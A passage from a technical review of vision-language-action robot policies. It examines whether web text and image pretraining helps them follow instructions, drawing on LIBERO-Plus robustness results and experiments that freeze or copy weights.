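The image and text data mattered most when the robot had to move objects that were absent from the robot data. With the image and text data in the mixture, the policy followed instructions well even without the stop-gradient. Because the policy was still learning from web data while it learned to act, it is hard to attribute these results to the starting weights alone. The benefit is less clear on a separate public set of tabletop tasks, where the protected policy scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

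In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model extra training before turning it into a policy. LoRA produced a more reliable starting point than updating every weight, which is another reason to change pretrained weights cautiously. Shi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with GPT-2.

### Do these policies use the instruction?

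A robot can succeed at a task given in words without using the words. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten existing policies, without retraining them, on LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways: reworded instructions, moved or added objects, and changes to the camera angle, the lighting, the background, the robot's starting pose and the image quality.

| Success rate, % | Original | Reworded instruction | Objects moved or added | New camera view |
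|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 4.3 |

Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes, but this may not show a good grasp of language. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks, although it fell substantially on the long tasks.

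They also asked the robot for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task. Several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target moved, so they had probably memorised where to reach.

*LangForce* (2026) traces the problem to training data in which the picture gives away the task. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction can add about the action is limited by how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known:

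$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\ell \mid v)\right]$$

If every kitchen scene in the data comes with only one instruction, the right-hand side is zero. A policy can then fit the data perfectly without using the instruction, however much its backbone learned from text.

LIBERO's four groups of tasks differ greatly in how much a policy needs the instruction to succeed. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified version of π0 received the same uninformative command, "do something", for every task. It still succeeded on 96.2% of the object tasks, 79.0% of the spatial tasks and 69.4% of the long tasks. It succeeded on only 5.4% of the goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. A high average on LIBERO is therefore poor evidence that language pretraining helped the policy understand instructions.

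The training data also give policies little practice with varied language. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their protected policy sometimes ignores instructions, and suspect similar correlations in its data.

Newer policies score higher on the altered tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy built on Qwen3.5 with four billion weights succeeded on 80.0% of all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants and 83.9% of those with reworded instructions. But rewording would not affect a policy that ignored its instructions completely, so this test can reward ignoring instructions, which it is meant to detect. Asking for a different object in the same scene is a more informative test.

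A policy's design can also matter more than the model inside it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which a planner turns free-form requests into simpler commands, so the part that controls the arm never receives the original wording. On LIBERO-Plus, the system scored 18.3 points higher than a similar policy with a frozen vision-language model. The paper attributes the gap to how information from the vision-language model reaches the policy.

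### Text or images?

Vision-language models learn from text and images together, and most comparisons with random weights remove both kinds of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by freezing parts of the network. Freezing the vision encoder of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL lowered its score from 3.86 to 2.86 on Calvin and from 48.0% to 24.0% on SimplerEnv. Freezing its word vectors made almost no difference. They conclude that vision is the main bottleneck.

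Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because the word vectors are only the language model's input table, and all the layers above it could still adapt. Freezing also tests whether a part needs to change, and a part that works well when frozen may have gained the most from pretraining. The clearest result concerns the vision encoder. When Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL's encoder to predict robot actions from real images, then froze it, the policy's SimplerEnv score rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. Features suited to answering questions about a picture evidently leave out information needed to control a robot arm.

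Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, tested weights that came from text more directly. They combined Qwen2.5, a language model trained on text, with a separate vision encoder, and added a four-layer network on top that outputs movements. This network started either from random weights or from a copy of the language model's last four layers. Both versions had the same architecture and trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, and then on LIBERO.

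| Success on LIBERO-Plus, % | Random output network | Copied from language model |
|---|---|---|
| All altered tasks | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Reworded instructions | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| Objects moved or added | 62.5 | 84.8 |
| New camera view | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| Image noise | 41.8 | 66.1 |
| New lighting | 74.0 | 97.4 |

Copying the layers added seven points overall but less than one point on reworded instructions. The large gains were on tests that changed the scene and the image, which have little to do with knowledge of language. Sun and colleagues found that the copied network put about four times as much attention on the instruction. They suggest that the copied network starts out compatible with the rest of the model, but call this an interpretation. Copying only the scale of the weights, as Wu and colleagues did with T5-small, would test whether anything learned from text is necessary.

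A simpler output network without copied weights scored 79.0%, so a better design raised the score nearly as much as copying the text weights did. Sun and colleagues also trained the output network with flow matching, which builds up a movement over several passes. In that test, the network that started with copied weights scored 2.2 points lower than the one that started with random weights, although the two also differed slightly in architecture.

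Enlarging the language model helped little. Going from half a billion to three billion weights added less than two points, and the seven-billion version scored two points lower than the three-billion one. Enlarging the vision encoder from 86 million to 400 million weights added 3.4 points, and an even larger encoder brought no further gain. Small differences are unreliable because most of these configurations were trained only once, and repeated runs of the main model varied by more than a point.

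Yu and colleagues compared a vision-language backbone with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. When both policies were trained only to predict actions, the one built on the two-billion-weight Qwen3.5 succeeded on 77.0% of a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 68.3% for the one built on DINOv2. Qwen's advantage came mainly from new camera views (80.0% against 37.9%) and new starting poses for the robot (68.0% against 33.0%). DINOv2 did better on reworded instructions (86.5% against 72.5%).

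That reversal might mean that the DINOv2 policy relied less on the words, but it must have used them to some extent. A version that also learned to predict later frames averaged 96.3% across the four task groups of the original LIBERO, so it must have scored at least 85% on the goal tasks, even if it scored 100% on the other three groups. The policy that received only "do something" scored 5.4% on the goal tasks.

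The DINOv2 policy also uses language pretraining, because a frozen language model with four billion weights encodes its instructions. The comparison therefore concerns only whether the part that processes images also benefits from learning from text. Yu and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the Qwen backbone is more than six times as large as DINOv2 and connects to the action network differently.

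None of these robot studies ran the experiment needed to separate the effects of text and image pretraining. It would require four versions of one policy, with the language layers either pretrained on text or random and the vision encoder either pretrained on images or random. The images would need to be uncaptioned, since captions would also expose the encoder to text. Training all four versions on several amounts of robot data, and testing them on scenes where only the instruction identifies the target, would also show how many demonstrations text pretraining saves.
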